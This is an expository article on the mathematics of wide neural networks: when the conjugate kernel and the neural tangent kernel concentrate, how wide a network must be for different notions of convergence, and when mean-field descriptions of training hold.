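# When the kernels of wide neural networks concentrate, and when a mean-field description of training is justified

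## What are the kernels of a neural network, and what does it mean for them to concentrate?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them gradually until the function's outputs match the correct answers on a set of examples. This process is hard to analyse because the effect of changing one weight depends on the current values of many others. Large networks offer a way around this difficulty because each layer consists of many similar units, called neurons, and an average over many similar random quantities is usually predictable even when the individual quantities are not. Statistical physics uses the same principle to describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without following individual molecules.

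The most important averages in a neural network are its kernels. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number measuring how similar they are. A network with random weights has random kernels, but in many networks this randomness fades as the width (the number of neurons in a layer) increases. The kernels then concentrate, meaning that the probability that they differ from a fixed value by more than any given amount goes to zero. When this happens, theorists may be able to replace the random network with deterministic equations, called a mean-field description. Whether this is justified depends largely on what else grows with the width.

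### Two kernels of one network

The plainest architecture is the fully connected network, in which every neuron receives the outputs of all neurons in the layer before. With a single hidden layer of $N$ neurons, it maps an input $x$, a list of $D$ numbers, to

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n\,\varphi(w_n\cdot x).$$

Neuron $n$ has $D$ input weights, collected in the vector $w_n$, and one output weight $a_n$. The activation function $\varphi$ is fixed and nonlinear, such as tanh or ReLU, $\varphi(z)=\max(0,z)$. All weights start as independent draws from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the inputs have length about 1. A sum of $N$ independent terms with random signs has a typical size of $\sqrt N$, so the factor $1/\sqrt N$ keeps the output's typical size from growing with the width $N$. A network of depth $L$ repeats this step through $L$ hidden layers.

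Given $P$ training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_P$, a kernel produces a kernel matrix, a $P\times P$ table whose entry $(i,j)$ compares $x_i$ with $x_j$. The conjugate kernel (CK) makes the comparison through the activations of a hidden layer:

$$K^{\rm CK}_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\varphi(w_n\cdot x_i)\,\varphi(w_n\cdot x_j).$$

*Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (Fan and Wang, 2020) explains that when only the output weights are trained, training is ordinary linear regression on the activations, and the conjugate kernel (CK) governs it.

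To cover the training of all weights, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel of that name, the NTK. It compares two inputs through the gradients of the output with respect to every weight in the network, $K^{\rm NTK}_{ij}=\nabla f(x_i)\cdot\nabla f(x_j)$. Two inputs are alike in this sense if a small change of weights that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. For one hidden layer the derivatives are

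$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial a_n}=\frac{\varphi(w_n\cdot x)}{\sqrt N},\qquad \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_n}=\frac{a_n\,\varphi'(w_n\cdot x)\,x}{\sqrt N},$$

and taking inner products gives

$$K^{\rm NTK}_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\Big[\varphi(w_n\cdot x_i)\varphi(w_n\cdot x_j)+a_n^2\,\varphi'(w_n\cdot x_i)\varphi'(w_n\cdot x_j)\;x_i\cdot x_j\Big].$$

The $\varphi\varphi$ part is the conjugate kernel (CK) again and comes from the output weights. The $\varphi'\varphi'$ part comes from the hidden weights. Their relative size, and therefore the NTK formula, depends on how the network is scaled. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, leave out the factor $1/\sqrt N$ and instead start the output weights with variance $1/N$. The untrained network behaves as before, but the hidden weights' share of the kernel is smaller by a factor of $N$ and vanishes as $N \to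 \infty$, leaving only the CK.

### How the NTK drives the training errors

Let $y_1,\dots,y_P$ be the correct answers, $e_i=f(x_i)-y_i$ the errors, and half the sum of the squared errors the loss. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It moves the vector $\theta$ of all weights in the direction in which the loss falls fastest:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_{j=1}^P e_j\,\nabla f(x_j).$$

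By the chain rule, the output on $x_i$ changes at the rate $\nabla f(x_i)\cdot d\theta/dt$. Inserting the line above turns the inner products of gradients into entries of the NTK, so that

$$\frac{de_i}{dt}=-\sum_{j=1}^P K^{\rm NTK}_{ij}(t)\,e_j,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{de}{dt}=-K^{\rm NTK}(t)\,e.$$

This error equation is exact at any width. The matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so it has $P$ perpendicular eigenvectors $v_\alpha$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_\alpha\ge 0$. Projecting the equation on one of them gives

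$$v_\alpha\cdot\frac{de}{dt}=-\lambda_\alpha\,(v_\alpha\cdot e).$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern of errors across the training set, and its eigenvalue is the rate at which that pattern is currently shrinking. Fan and Wang stress that this holds at every instant, whether or not the kernel changes. If the kernel stays constant, the equation has the solution $v_\alpha\cdot e(t)=e^{-\lambda_\alpha t}\,v_\alpha\cdot e(0)$, so each of the $P$ patterns decays exponentially and independently of the others. Patterns with large eigenvalues disappear early, and a pattern with eigenvalue zero never does. Jacot and colleagues took this as an argument for early stopping, the practice of ending training before the loss reaches its minimum.

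The same derivation applies to an input $x$ outside the training set, whose output changes at the rate $-\sum_j K^{\rm NTK}(x,x_j)\,e_j$. A constant kernel therefore determines the trained network's output at every input, apart from a term that depends on the random initial function. In the limit of long training, the rest of the prediction is that of kernel regression, which fits the data with a weighted sum of the functions $K(\cdot,x_j)$. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023) work out this solution in full in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*.

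### Why width should make the kernels deterministic

Both kernels of the one-hidden-layer network are averages over $N$ neurons, and each term involves one neuron only. At initialization the neurons are independent and follow the same distribution. By the law of large numbers, such an average approaches the expected value for a single random neuron:

$$K^{\rm CK}_\infty(x,x')=\mathbb E_w\big[\varphi(w\cdot x)\varphi(w\cdot x')\big],$$

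$$K^{\rm NTK}_\infty(x,x')=K^{\rm CK}_\infty(x,x')+(x\cdot x')\;\mathbb E_w\big[\varphi'(w\cdot x)\varphi'(w\cdot x')\big].$$

The output weights have dropped out because $a_n^2$ has mean 1.

For ReLU both expectations have closed forms. If two inputs of length 1 form an angle $\vartheta$, the limiting CK is $[\sin\vartheta+(\pi-\vartheta)\cos\vartheta]/2\pi$, and the expectation of $\varphi'\varphi'$ is $(\pi-\vartheta)/2\pi$, the probability that both inputs activate the neuron. Two perpendicular training inputs therefore have the limiting NTK matrix

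$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.16\\0.16&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 1.16 for an error that is the same on both inputs and 0.84 for errors that are equal and opposite. The shared error shrinks almost 40 percent faster. An actual network scatters around these values. The diagonal entries of its CK have the limit 0.5, and they typically miss it by about 0.11 with 100 neurons and by 0.011 with 10,000.

The sample size in the law of large numbers is the number of independent neurons, which can be less than $N$. For example, Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, initializes the neurons in pairs that are identical except for their output weights, $+1$ and $-1$, a common way to make the untrained network's output exactly zero. The kernel is then an average of $N/2$ independent terms.

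Depth complicates the argument, because the neurons of a deeper layer share the same random inputs from the layer below and are no longer independent. Once the activations of the lower layer are fixed, however, they are independent again, and their inputs are normally distributed with the lower layer's CK as covariance. Jacot and colleagues could therefore proceed layer by layer: when one layer is wide enough for its kernel to settle, the next layer's kernel becomes an average of nearly independent terms with a known distribution. For a network without bias terms the limits obey the recursion

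$$\Sigma_\ell(x,x')=\mathbb E[\varphi(u)\varphi(v)],\qquad \Theta_\ell(x,x')=\Sigma_\ell(x,x')+\mathbb E[\varphi'(u)\varphi'(v)]\;\Theta_{\ell-1}(x,x'),$$

where $(u,v)$ is a pair of normal variables whose variances and covariance come from $\Sigma_{\ell-1}$, and $\Sigma_0=\Theta_0=x\cdot x'$. Here $\Sigma_\ell$ is the limiting CK of layer $\ell$, and $\Theta_L$ is the limiting NTK. Their 2018 theorem states that the NTK at initialization converges in probability to this limit as the hidden layers widen, for fixed depth and fixed inputs.

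The output of an untrained network stays random as its width grows, even though its kernels concentrate. The output is a sum of $N$ independent random terms divided by $\sqrt N$, so the central limit theorem applies rather than the law of large numbers. At infinite width, the outputs on any set of inputs are jointly normal with covariance $K^{\rm CK}_\infty$, which makes the network a Gaussian process. Neal (1994) found this limit for one hidden layer, and two years later Williams calculated the covariance for particular activations in *Computing with infinite networks*. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and the paper by Jacot and colleagues extended the limit to deep networks.

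For fixed hidden weights, the outputs are linear in the normally distributed output weights, so they are exactly normal at every width, with covariance $K^{\rm CK}$. The outputs of a finite network therefore deviate from normality only because the CK is random, and this deviation disappears as the CK concentrates.

Later work has made the Gaussian limit more general and more precise. Hanin's *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) gave a new proof for fully connected networks of any fixed depth. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) starts from a 2023 theorem by Trevisan, in which the distance to the limit shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, and extends the comparison to training. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives explicit bounds for non-Gaussian initial weights.

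### Three meanings of "the kernel converges"

Entrywise convergence means that each entry $K_{ij}$ approaches its limit. Operator-norm convergence means that the largest factor by which the error matrix $E=K-K_\infty$ can stretch any vector in sample space goes to zero. Convergence of the spectrum means only that the histogram of the $P$ eigenvalues of $K$ approaches a fixed shape, the limiting spectrum.

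As long as $P$ is fixed, the entrywise and operator-norm statements are equivalent, because

$$\max_{ij}|E_{ij}|\;\le\;\|E\|\;\le\;P\,\max_{ij}|E_{ij}|.$$

Textbook proofs rely on this inequality. Petersen and Zech, for example, prove that the kernel converges for each pair of inputs, then deduce bounds on all eigenvalues at a width that depends on $P$. When $P$ grows along with the width, the factor $P$ on the right can cancel the decrease in the entries.

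A small example makes the difference visible. Let the supposed limit be the identity matrix, take $P=4$, and let the actual kernel matrix be

$$K=I+\tfrac12 H,\qquad H=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every entry of $K$ differs from the identity's by $1/4$. Since $H^2=I$ and the diagonal of $H$ sums to zero, $H$ has eigenvalues $+1$ and $-1$, twice each, so $K$ has eigenvalues $3/2$ and $1/2$. The sign pattern extends to $P=8,16,32$ and so on, with every entry of $H$ equal to $\pm1/\sqrt P$. At $P=1024$ the entries of $K$ are off by only $1/64$, but half the eigenvalues are still $3/2$ and the other half $1/2$. So as $P$ grows, the entries converge to those of the identity, while the operator-norm error stays at $1/2$. The eigenvalue histogram also converges, but to equal spikes at $1/2$ and $3/2$ instead of the identity's single spike at 1.

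The entrywise limit predicts that at $t=4$ every error pattern has fallen to $e^{-4}$, about 2 percent of its initial size, but half of the patterns are still at $e^{-2}$, about 14 percent.

A matrix can also be wrong even though its eigenvalue histogram is right. Adding $1/P$ to every entry of the $P \times P$ identity raises one eigenvalue to 2, the one for errors that are constant across all samples, and leaves the other $P-1$ at 1. For large $P$ this barely changes the histogram, but the operator-norm error is 1, and an error shared equally by all samples shrinks at twice the expected rate. Fan and Wang note that their theorem on limiting spectra leaves the largest and smallest eigenvalues open.

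Nor does a fixed histogram imply that the entries settle. In the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&s/2\\s/2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

let a coin toss decide whether $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The eigenvalues are $1/2$ and $3/2$ either way. But if both samples have the label 1 and the network starts at zero, the error decays at rate $3/2$ after one outcome of the toss and at rate $1/2$ after the other.

Operator-norm convergence is the strongest of these properties. It implies entrywise convergence and places each eigenvalue of $K$ within $\|E\|$ of the corresponding eigenvalue of the limit. Proofs that training succeeds usually rely on this eigenvalue bound, since they require the smallest eigenvalue to stay above zero. When $P$ grows in proportion to $N$, the CK of a neural network has a limiting spectrum but does not concentrate in operator norm. *Deformed semicircle law and concentration of nonlinear random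 matrices* (Wang and Zhu, 2021) points this out and proves that the CK does concentrate once $N$ is much larger than $P$.

### From the first moment to the whole of training

The limits so far are for an untrained network. Training makes the neurons depend on one another, since every weight is updated using errors that all the neurons produce together, so the law of large numbers for independent draws no longer applies directly. Jacot and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for training, which states that the NTK stays at its initial limit throughout a time interval $[0,T]$, provided the accumulated size of the errors over that interval stays bounded as the width grows. Because of the factor $1/\sqrt N$, each weight moves by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$, which is too little to alter the kernel, although the $N$ small movements together change the output substantially.

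A rigorous version of this argument has to avoid circularity. The kernel stays nearly constant only if the weights move little, and the weights move little only if the errors decay quickly, which in turn requires a nearly constant kernel. Zhu resolved this circularity for networks with one hidden layer, in a proof that gives explicit widths and that the proof-checking software Lean has verified. For a tanh network with 16 training inputs in 8 dimensions, the proof requires roughly $2\times10^8$ neurons for concentration at initialization and at least $2.5\times10^{15}$ for constancy during training. These widths are sufficient for the bounds to hold, and real networks probably need far fewer neurons. Constancy is much harder to guarantee than concentration in this proof, but it isn't necessary for predictability, because under a different output scaling a kernel can change a great deal and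 still follow a deterministic path.

A mean-field description depends on that predictability. In a one-hidden-layer network of $N$ neurons, each neuron responds to the others only through the errors, and the errors depend on the neurons only through an average. If this average becomes deterministic as $N$ grows, every neuron moves in the same known environment. One equation for a typical neuron can then replace the $N$ coupled equations, together with the condition that averaging over typical neurons reproduces the environment. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews the main forms of this idea. For one hidden layer, a single equation describes how the density of neurons over weight space changes during training. For deep networks, dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) follows one representative neuron along with correlation functions, which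 relate activity at different times, and response functions, which describe how activity at one time depends on disturbances at another. These equations need averages that stay deterministic throughout training, which concentration at $t=0$ does not guarantee. They also need propagation of chaos, meaning that neurons that start out independent remain nearly independent.

The classical theorems let $N$ grow while the number of samples, the input dimension, the depth and the training time stay fixed. Real networks are large in several of these respects at once, and the result can depend on the order in which the limits are taken. For the linear activation $\varphi(z)=z$, Fan and Wang note that the CK converges to the matrix of inner products of the inputs if $P$ is fixed, but that its limiting spectrum contains an additional noise component if $P$ is proportional to $N$. The input dimension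 can change the limiting kernel itself. According to *Resolution-Independent Analysis of Encoder–Decoder Operator Learning via Limiting Kernels* (2026), unless the NTK of a network with one hidden layer is rescaled, it degenerates in high dimension into a kernel that can represent only linear functions plus a constant.

| Quantity | While it stays fixed as $N$ grows | When it grows as well |
|---|---|---|
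| Training samples $P$ | Entrywise and operator-norm convergence are equivalent | For $P$ proportional to $N$, the CK keeps a limiting spectrum but does not concentrate in operator norm (Wang and Zhu) |
| Input dimension $D$ | The limit is a fixed, generally nonlinear kernel | Without rescaling, the limiting NTK can flatten into a linear kernel plus a constant (*Resolution-Independent Analysis of Encoder–Decoder Operator Learning via Limiting Kernels*) |
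| Depth $L$ | The layer-by-layer recursion gives a deterministic limit | The ratio $L/N$ controls the deviations from the limit (Bahri and colleagues) |
| Training time $t$ | The NTK stays at its initial limit if the accumulated errors remain bounded (Jacot and colleagues) | For one hidden layer, constancy holds for all $t$ if the limiting NTK has a positive smallest eigenvalue and $N$ is large enough (Zhu); otherwise small changes can add up |

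## How wide must an untrained network be for its kernels to match their limits?

The required width depends on how closely the kernel matrix has to follow its limit. The width $N$ needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of training samples $P$ for every entry to be accurate, but it has to exceed $P$ by a large factor for the whole matrix to be accurate in operator norm. Training depends mainly on the smallest eigenvalue, and the width needed to preserve it varies greatly with the data.

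### Matching every entry

Suppose the activation is bounded, $|\varphi|\le M$. Each entry of the conjugate kernel (CK) is then an average of $N$ independent terms between $-M^2$ and $M^2$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its expected value:

$$\Pr\big(|K_{ij}-K_{\infty,ij}|\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{N\varepsilon^2}{2M^4}\Big).$$

A symmetric $P\times P$ matrix has $P(P+1)/2$ different entries. The probability that at least one of them misses by $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, a step called the union bound. It holds even though all the entries depend on the same neurons. To push the sum below a failure probability $\delta$, it is enough that

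$$N\;\ge\;\frac{2M^4}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{P(P+1)}{\delta}.$$

$P$ appears only inside the logarithm because each entry's failure probability falls exponentially with $N$, while the number of entries grows like $P^2$. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to ReLU, which is unbounded, but similar inequalities for products of normal variables give the same dependence on $P$.

For example, let the activation be the sign function, $\varphi(z)=+1$ for $z\ge0$ and $-1$ otherwise, and take $P$ mutually perpendicular inputs of length 1, which requires $D\ge P$. Then $w\cdot x_1,\dots,w\cdot x_P$ are independent normal variables, so each neuron outputs $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently for each input. The diagonal entries of the CK equal 1 at any width. The off-diagonal entries are averages of $N$ independent random signs and tend to 0 as $N$ grows, so the limit is the identity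 matrix.

With $P=1{,}000$ there are 499,500 different off-diagonal entries. To keep all of them within 0.05 of zero with 99 percent probability, it suffices that

$$N\ge\frac{2}{0.05^2}\,\ln\frac{1000\cdot 999}{0.01}\approx 800\times18.42\approx14{,}700.$$

For a million inputs the same formula gives about 25,800, less than twice as many neurons for a thousand times as many samples.

The argument can also cover all possible inputs at once. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) places a finite net of points on a sphere of radius $\sqrt D$, applies Hoeffding's inequality at those points, and extends the estimate to the points in between. A net with spacing $s$ has at most $(3\sqrt D/s)^D$ points. The logarithm of this number, which is roughly proportional to $D$, replaces $\ln P$ in the required width.

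### Matching the whole matrix

With 14,700 neurons, the sign network's CK has accurate entries, but as a matrix it is still far from the identity. Let $E=K-K_\infty$ be the error. The average of its squared eigenvalues equals the sum of its squared entries divided by $P$. Each off-diagonal entry has variance $1/N$, so this average is about $P/N=0.068$, and a typical eigenvalue of $K$ differs from its limit of 1 by about 0.26. The largest squared eigenvalue of $E$ is at least the average, so the operator-norm error cannot be much smaller than $\sqrt{P/N}$ in this example. According to the exact spectrum derived in the next section, the largest eigenvalue error is about 0.59.

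One way to control the operator norm is to demand much more accurate entries. Since $\|E\|\le P\max_{ij}|E_{ij}|$, entries accurate to $0.05/P$ are sufficient, but for $P=1{,}000$ this takes about 15 billion neurons. The matrix Bernstein inequality is far more economical because it treats each neuron's contribution as a single random matrix. Let $A_n$ be the matrix with entries $\varphi(w_n\cdot x_i)\varphi(w_n\cdot x_j)$ and write

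$$K-K_\infty=\sum_{n=1}^N X_n,\qquad X_n=\frac{A_n-\mathbb E A_n}{N}.$$

If no $X_n$ has operator norm above $R$, and $v$ is at least the operator norm of $\sum_n\mathbb E X_n^2$, then

$$\Pr\big(\|K-K_\infty\|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2P\exp\!\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2v+2Rt/3}\Big).$$

The proof follows the one for ordinary random numbers, with the trace of a matrix exponential in place of the exponential. The factor $P$ appears because the trace sums $P$ eigenvalues.

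For the sign network, $A_n=ss^{\top}$, where $s$ is the vector of the $P$ coin tosses. Because $A_n^2=PA_n$ and $\mathbb E A_n=I$, we have $\mathbb E(A_n-I)^2=(P-1)I$. Both $v$ and $R$ therefore equal $(P-1)/N$, and the operator-norm error is at most of order $\sqrt{P\ln P/N}$. For $t=0.05$, $P=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the inequality requires 9.9 million neurons.

In 2021 Wang and Zhu removed the logarithm. For one hidden layer with normally distributed weights, they proved that with probability at least $1-4e^{-2P}$

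$$\|K^{\rm CK}-K^{\rm CK}_\infty\|\;\le\;C\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac PN}+\tfrac PN\Big)\Lambda^2\|X\|^2+32B\Lambda^2\|X\|\sqrt{\tfrac PN}.$$

Here $C$ is a universal constant, $X$ is the $D\times P$ matrix whose columns are the inputs, and $\Lambda$ is the activation's Lipschitz constant, meaning its steepest slope. The constant $B$ satisfies $\sum_i(\|x_i\|^2-1)^2\le B^2$, so it limits how much the inputs' lengths differ from 1. If $\Lambda$, $B$ and $\|X\|$ stay bounded and $N\ge P$, the error is of order $\sqrt{P/N}$. Wang and Zhu also showed that this order is the best possible.

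Their proof handles one direction in sample space at a time. For a vector $u$ of length 1,

$$u\cdot K^{\rm CK}u=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\Big(\sum_{i=1}^P u_i\,\varphi(w_n\cdot x_i)\Big)^2,$$

which is again an average of $N$ independent terms. A finite net of at most $9^P$ directions is dense enough to control all the others. A union bound over $9^P$ directions contributes $\ln 9^P\approx2.2P$ to the required width, whereas a union bound over the entries contributes only about $2\ln P$. The difference between the two kinds of convergence comes down to this count.

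The theorem's conditions matter in practice because the inner sum over $i$ varies little from neuron to neuron only if the activation has bounded slope and $\|X\|$ is moderate. Since $\|X\|^2\ge P/D$ for inputs of length 1, $\|X\|$ can stay bounded only while $P$ is at most a fixed multiple of $D$. For independent random points on the unit sphere, $\|X\|$ stays bounded when $D$ grows in proportion to $P$. If the inputs cluster around one direction, $\|X\|^2$ approaches $P$ and the bound becomes useless.

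The activation must also average to zero under the normal distribution. ReLU has mean 0.4, which must be subtracted. Otherwise, the CK has one eigenvalue of order $P$, and the operator-norm error grows like $P/\sqrt N$. The theorem does not cover the sign function because it jumps at zero. But when the inputs are perpendicular, the sign function's CK comes from a matrix of independent random $\pm 1$ entries, for which the same rate is a classical result.

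The hidden weights' part of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) converges faster than the CK part. Each neuron contributes a matrix to it with operator norm at most $a_n^2\Lambda^2\|X\|^2$, which does not grow with $P$ if $\|X\|$ is bounded. Wang and Zhu obtain an error of order $\sqrt{\ln P/N}$ for this part, so the CK part determines how wide the network must be for the full NTK to match its limit.

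### The smallest eigenvalue

Training does not need every eigenvalue to be accurate. The error equation $de/dt=-K^{\rm NTK}e$ implies

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|e\|^2=-2\,e\cdot K^{\rm NTK}e\;\le\;-2\lambda_{\min}\|e\|^2,$$

so the errors shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$ for as long as the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ stays above some $\lambda>0$. An inaccurate large eigenvalue only changes how quickly an error that shrinks anyway disappears.

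Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting NTK, and let $E$ be the difference between the actual kernel and this limit. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue moves by more than the operator norm $\|E\|$, so if $\|E\| \le \lambda_0/2$, the actual kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at least $\lambda_0/2$. *Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) writes out this standard step. When the error is of order $\sqrt{P/N}$, keeping it within $\lambda_0/2$ requires a width $N$ of order $P/\lambda_0^2$.

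Bounding the kernel's smallest eigenvalue only from below takes fewer neurons. No neuron's contribution $A_n$ has a negative eigenvalue, so the kernel's smallest eigenvalue can be too small only if too few neurons contribute along some direction. The matrix Chernoff inequality uses this fact and requires a width of order $P\ln P/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel. Wang and Zhu mention a 2020 theorem of this type by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi for one hidden layer. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) controls the smallest eigenvalues of every layer in a deep network of fixed depth, with layers of width of order $(P/\lambda)\ln(P/\lambda)\ln P$.

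For the sign network, the widths that guarantee each kind of accuracy with 99 percent probability are:

| Requirement on the CK | Argument | $P=1{,}000$ | $P=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry within 0.05 | Hoeffding and union bound | 14,700 | 25,800 |
| Smallest eigenvalue at least 1/2 | Matrix Chernoff | 92,000 | 150 million |
| Operator norm within 0.05 | Matrix Bernstein | 9.9 million | 16 billion |
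| Operator norm within 0.05 | Accuracy of each entry | 15 billion | $2.6\times10^{16}$ |

All of this presupposes that the limiting kernel has a positive smallest eigenvalue. For inputs of length 1, the limiting CK can be written as a power series,

$$K^{\rm CK}_\infty(x,x')=\sum_{k\ge0}\zeta_k^2\,(x\cdot x')^k,$$

where $\zeta_k$ are the activation's Hermite coefficients, its coordinates in a basis of polynomials that are orthogonal under the normal distribution. Suppose the activation has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two inputs have an inner product larger than $\epsilon$ in size. The terms with $k\ge4$ then have off-diagonal entries of at most $\epsilon^4$ and add $1-\zeta_1^2-\zeta_2^2-\zeta_3^2$ to the diagonal. The terms with $k\le3$ have no negative eigenvalues. Wang and Zhu therefore obtain a smallest eigenvalue of at least about $1-\zeta_1^2-\zeta_2^2-\zeta_3^2$ when $P\epsilon^4$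 is small, provided that $N$ is much larger than $P$. The activation also has to be nonlinear, since for a linear one the kernel is as degenerate as the inputs themselves.

When $N<P$, the CK's smallest eigenvalue is zero, because the CK is a sum of $N$ rank-one matrices and so has rank at most $N$. The NTK does not have this limitation, since the hidden layer has $ND$ weights. For nearly perpendicular inputs, Wang and Zhu bound the NTK's smallest eigenvalue away from zero when $N$ is much larger than $\ln P$. A network with far fewer neurons than samples can therefore start with an NTK that lets every error pattern shrink during training.

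$\lambda_0$ is small mainly when some inputs are similar. For ReLU and two inputs, the smaller eigenvalue of the limiting NTK falls from 0.84 when the inputs are perpendicular to about 0.02 when the angle between them is 0.1 radians. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) notes that a 2024 lower bound by Karhadkar and colleagues depends on how well separated the inputs are, so the smallest eigenvalue may fall towards zero as the dataset grows. When the inputs are random, $\lambda_0$ is random too, so *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) defines an event on which $\lambda_0$ exceeds a threshold and derives its convergence guarantee on that event.

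In some settings, one can test before training whether the limiting NTK is positive definite. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (Lyu, 2026) studies networks that learn to satisfy a differential equation at sampled points. Each entry of the kernel matrix then corresponds to a pair of sampled constraints (equations or boundary conditions) instead of a pair of training examples. Under mild conditions on the activation and the initial weights, the limiting NTK is positive definite exactly when no sampled constraint is a linear combination of the others, which one can check by computing the rank of a finite matrix.

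### A computer-checked proof and its widths

Hao Zhu's Lean-verified proof of November 2026 runs from matrix concentration to the end of training. It covers smooth bounded activations and the paired initialization. If $\lambda_0>0$ and the network is wide enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gradient flow exists, is unique and satisfies

$$\|e(t)\|^2\le\|y\|^2e^{-\lambda_0t/2}$$

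at all times $t$. Zhu first applies matrix Bernstein separately to the two parts of the NTK, with tolerance $\lambda_0/4$ each, which leaves a smallest eigenvalue of at least $\lambda_0/2$ at initialization. The rest of the proof shows that no neuron moves far enough to destroy this bound. An earlier version assumed that limit on the neurons' movement, and the current one proves it. The theorem excludes ReLU and takes $\lambda_0>0$ as an assumption.

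The Lean formalization also exposed a loose step in the usual use of matrix Bernstein. Many proofs replace the variance $v$ with the larger quantity $NR^2$, as if every neuron contributed its maximum in the same direction, but different neurons contribute mostly in different directions. For the sign network, this replaces $(P-1)/N$ with $(P-1)^2/N$, which raises the required width from 9.9 million to 9.7 billion when $P=1{,}000$. The sharper variance was already a classical refinement. The loose step became visible because Zhu had stated the Lean theorem with the variance as an explicit input, which also allowed the sharper value to be used without a new proof of the inequality.

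Zhu measured the reduction in the width sufficient for the concentration step in tanh networks, with a tolerance of 0.3 and a failure probability of 1 percent, on ten random draws of the inputs. For 16 inputs in 8 dimensions, it fell from about 400,000 neurons to between 7,500 and 11,200, a factor of 36 to 53. For 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, it fell from 1.7 million to between 14,200 and 18,300, a factor of 94 to 121. Lean certifies the inequality, but the ratios come from numerical simulation.

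A tolerance of 0.3 is too large for training, however, because $\lambda_0$ lies between 0.05 and 0.09 in these examples. Even with the sharper variance, a tolerance of $\lambda_0/2$ requires between 550,000 and 1.4 million neurons for the 16 inputs.

Zhu acknowledges that the required widths remain far beyond those of practical networks. The saving applies only to the first step, and the complete theorem still uses the cruder variance. The theorem's largest width requirement, of order $P^4/\lambda_0^4$, comes from keeping the kernel nearly constant during training, not from concentration. This requirement is the source of the $2.5\times10^{15}$ neurons quoted earlier.

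Experiments suggest that widths much smaller than the theory requires are enough. Lyu's convergence theorem requires networks more than twelve orders of magnitude wider than those in the accompanying experiments. Yet in 770 training runs, every network with more than 16 neurons had a smallest kernel eigenvalue of at least half the reference value at every checkpoint, and the loss decreased in every run.

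### From the kernel to the network's outputs

The concentration of the CK also determines how close an untrained network's outputs are to a Gaussian process. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, measured this closeness by the quadratic Wasserstein distance. To compute it, one pairs draws from the two distributions so that their root mean square distance is as small as possible. They started from a bound by Basteri and Trevisan of the form $C/\sqrt N$, where

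$$C=\frac{\text{typical size of one neuron's fluctuation in the kernel matrix}}{\sqrt{\text{smallest positive eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix}}}.$$

The numerator grows at most like $P$. If the smallest positive eigenvalue grows in proportion to $P$, the denominator grows like $\sqrt P$, so the distance is at most of order $\sqrt{P/N}$.

The distance grows with $P$ because it adds up errors over all inputs. A vector of $P$ errors of similar size has a length proportional to $\sqrt P$, so the error per input is of order $1/\sqrt N$. Wiederhold and colleagues used this to compare the network and the Gaussian process as whole functions, by placing an ever finer grid over a region of input space. The error per grid point stays under the same bound as the gaps between points, which the bound does not cover, shrink to zero. For a polynomial activation, the functions cannot spike between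 grid points, so a small average error implies a small maximum error. The largest difference over the region is then of order $1/\sqrt N$, with a constant that does not depend on $P$.

This result does not extend directly to activations such as tanh. The smallest positive eigenvalue can grow as fast as $P$ only if the kernel matrix has bounded rank, as it does for polynomial activations. For most other activations, each new input raises the rank, and Wiederhold and colleagues expect a slower rate that worsens as the input dimension grows.

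For a fixed set of inputs whose limiting kernel matrix is invertible, Trevisan's 2023 work improves the general $1/\sqrt N$ rate to $1/N$. The CK's fluctuations are of order $1/\sqrt N$ but average to zero, so they affect the output distribution only through their squares, which are of order $1/N$.

### Deeper networks and other architectures

Jacot and colleagues let the layers grow wide one after another, which does not match real networks. Yang (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, let all widths grow together and covered convolutional networks, recurrent networks and attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different parts of a sequence. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, proved that the NTK at initialization converges to a deterministic limit for any architecture whose forward and backward passes consist of matrix multiplications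 and functions applied coordinate by coordinate. This includes batch normalization, which the 2019 theorem on the NTK had excluded.

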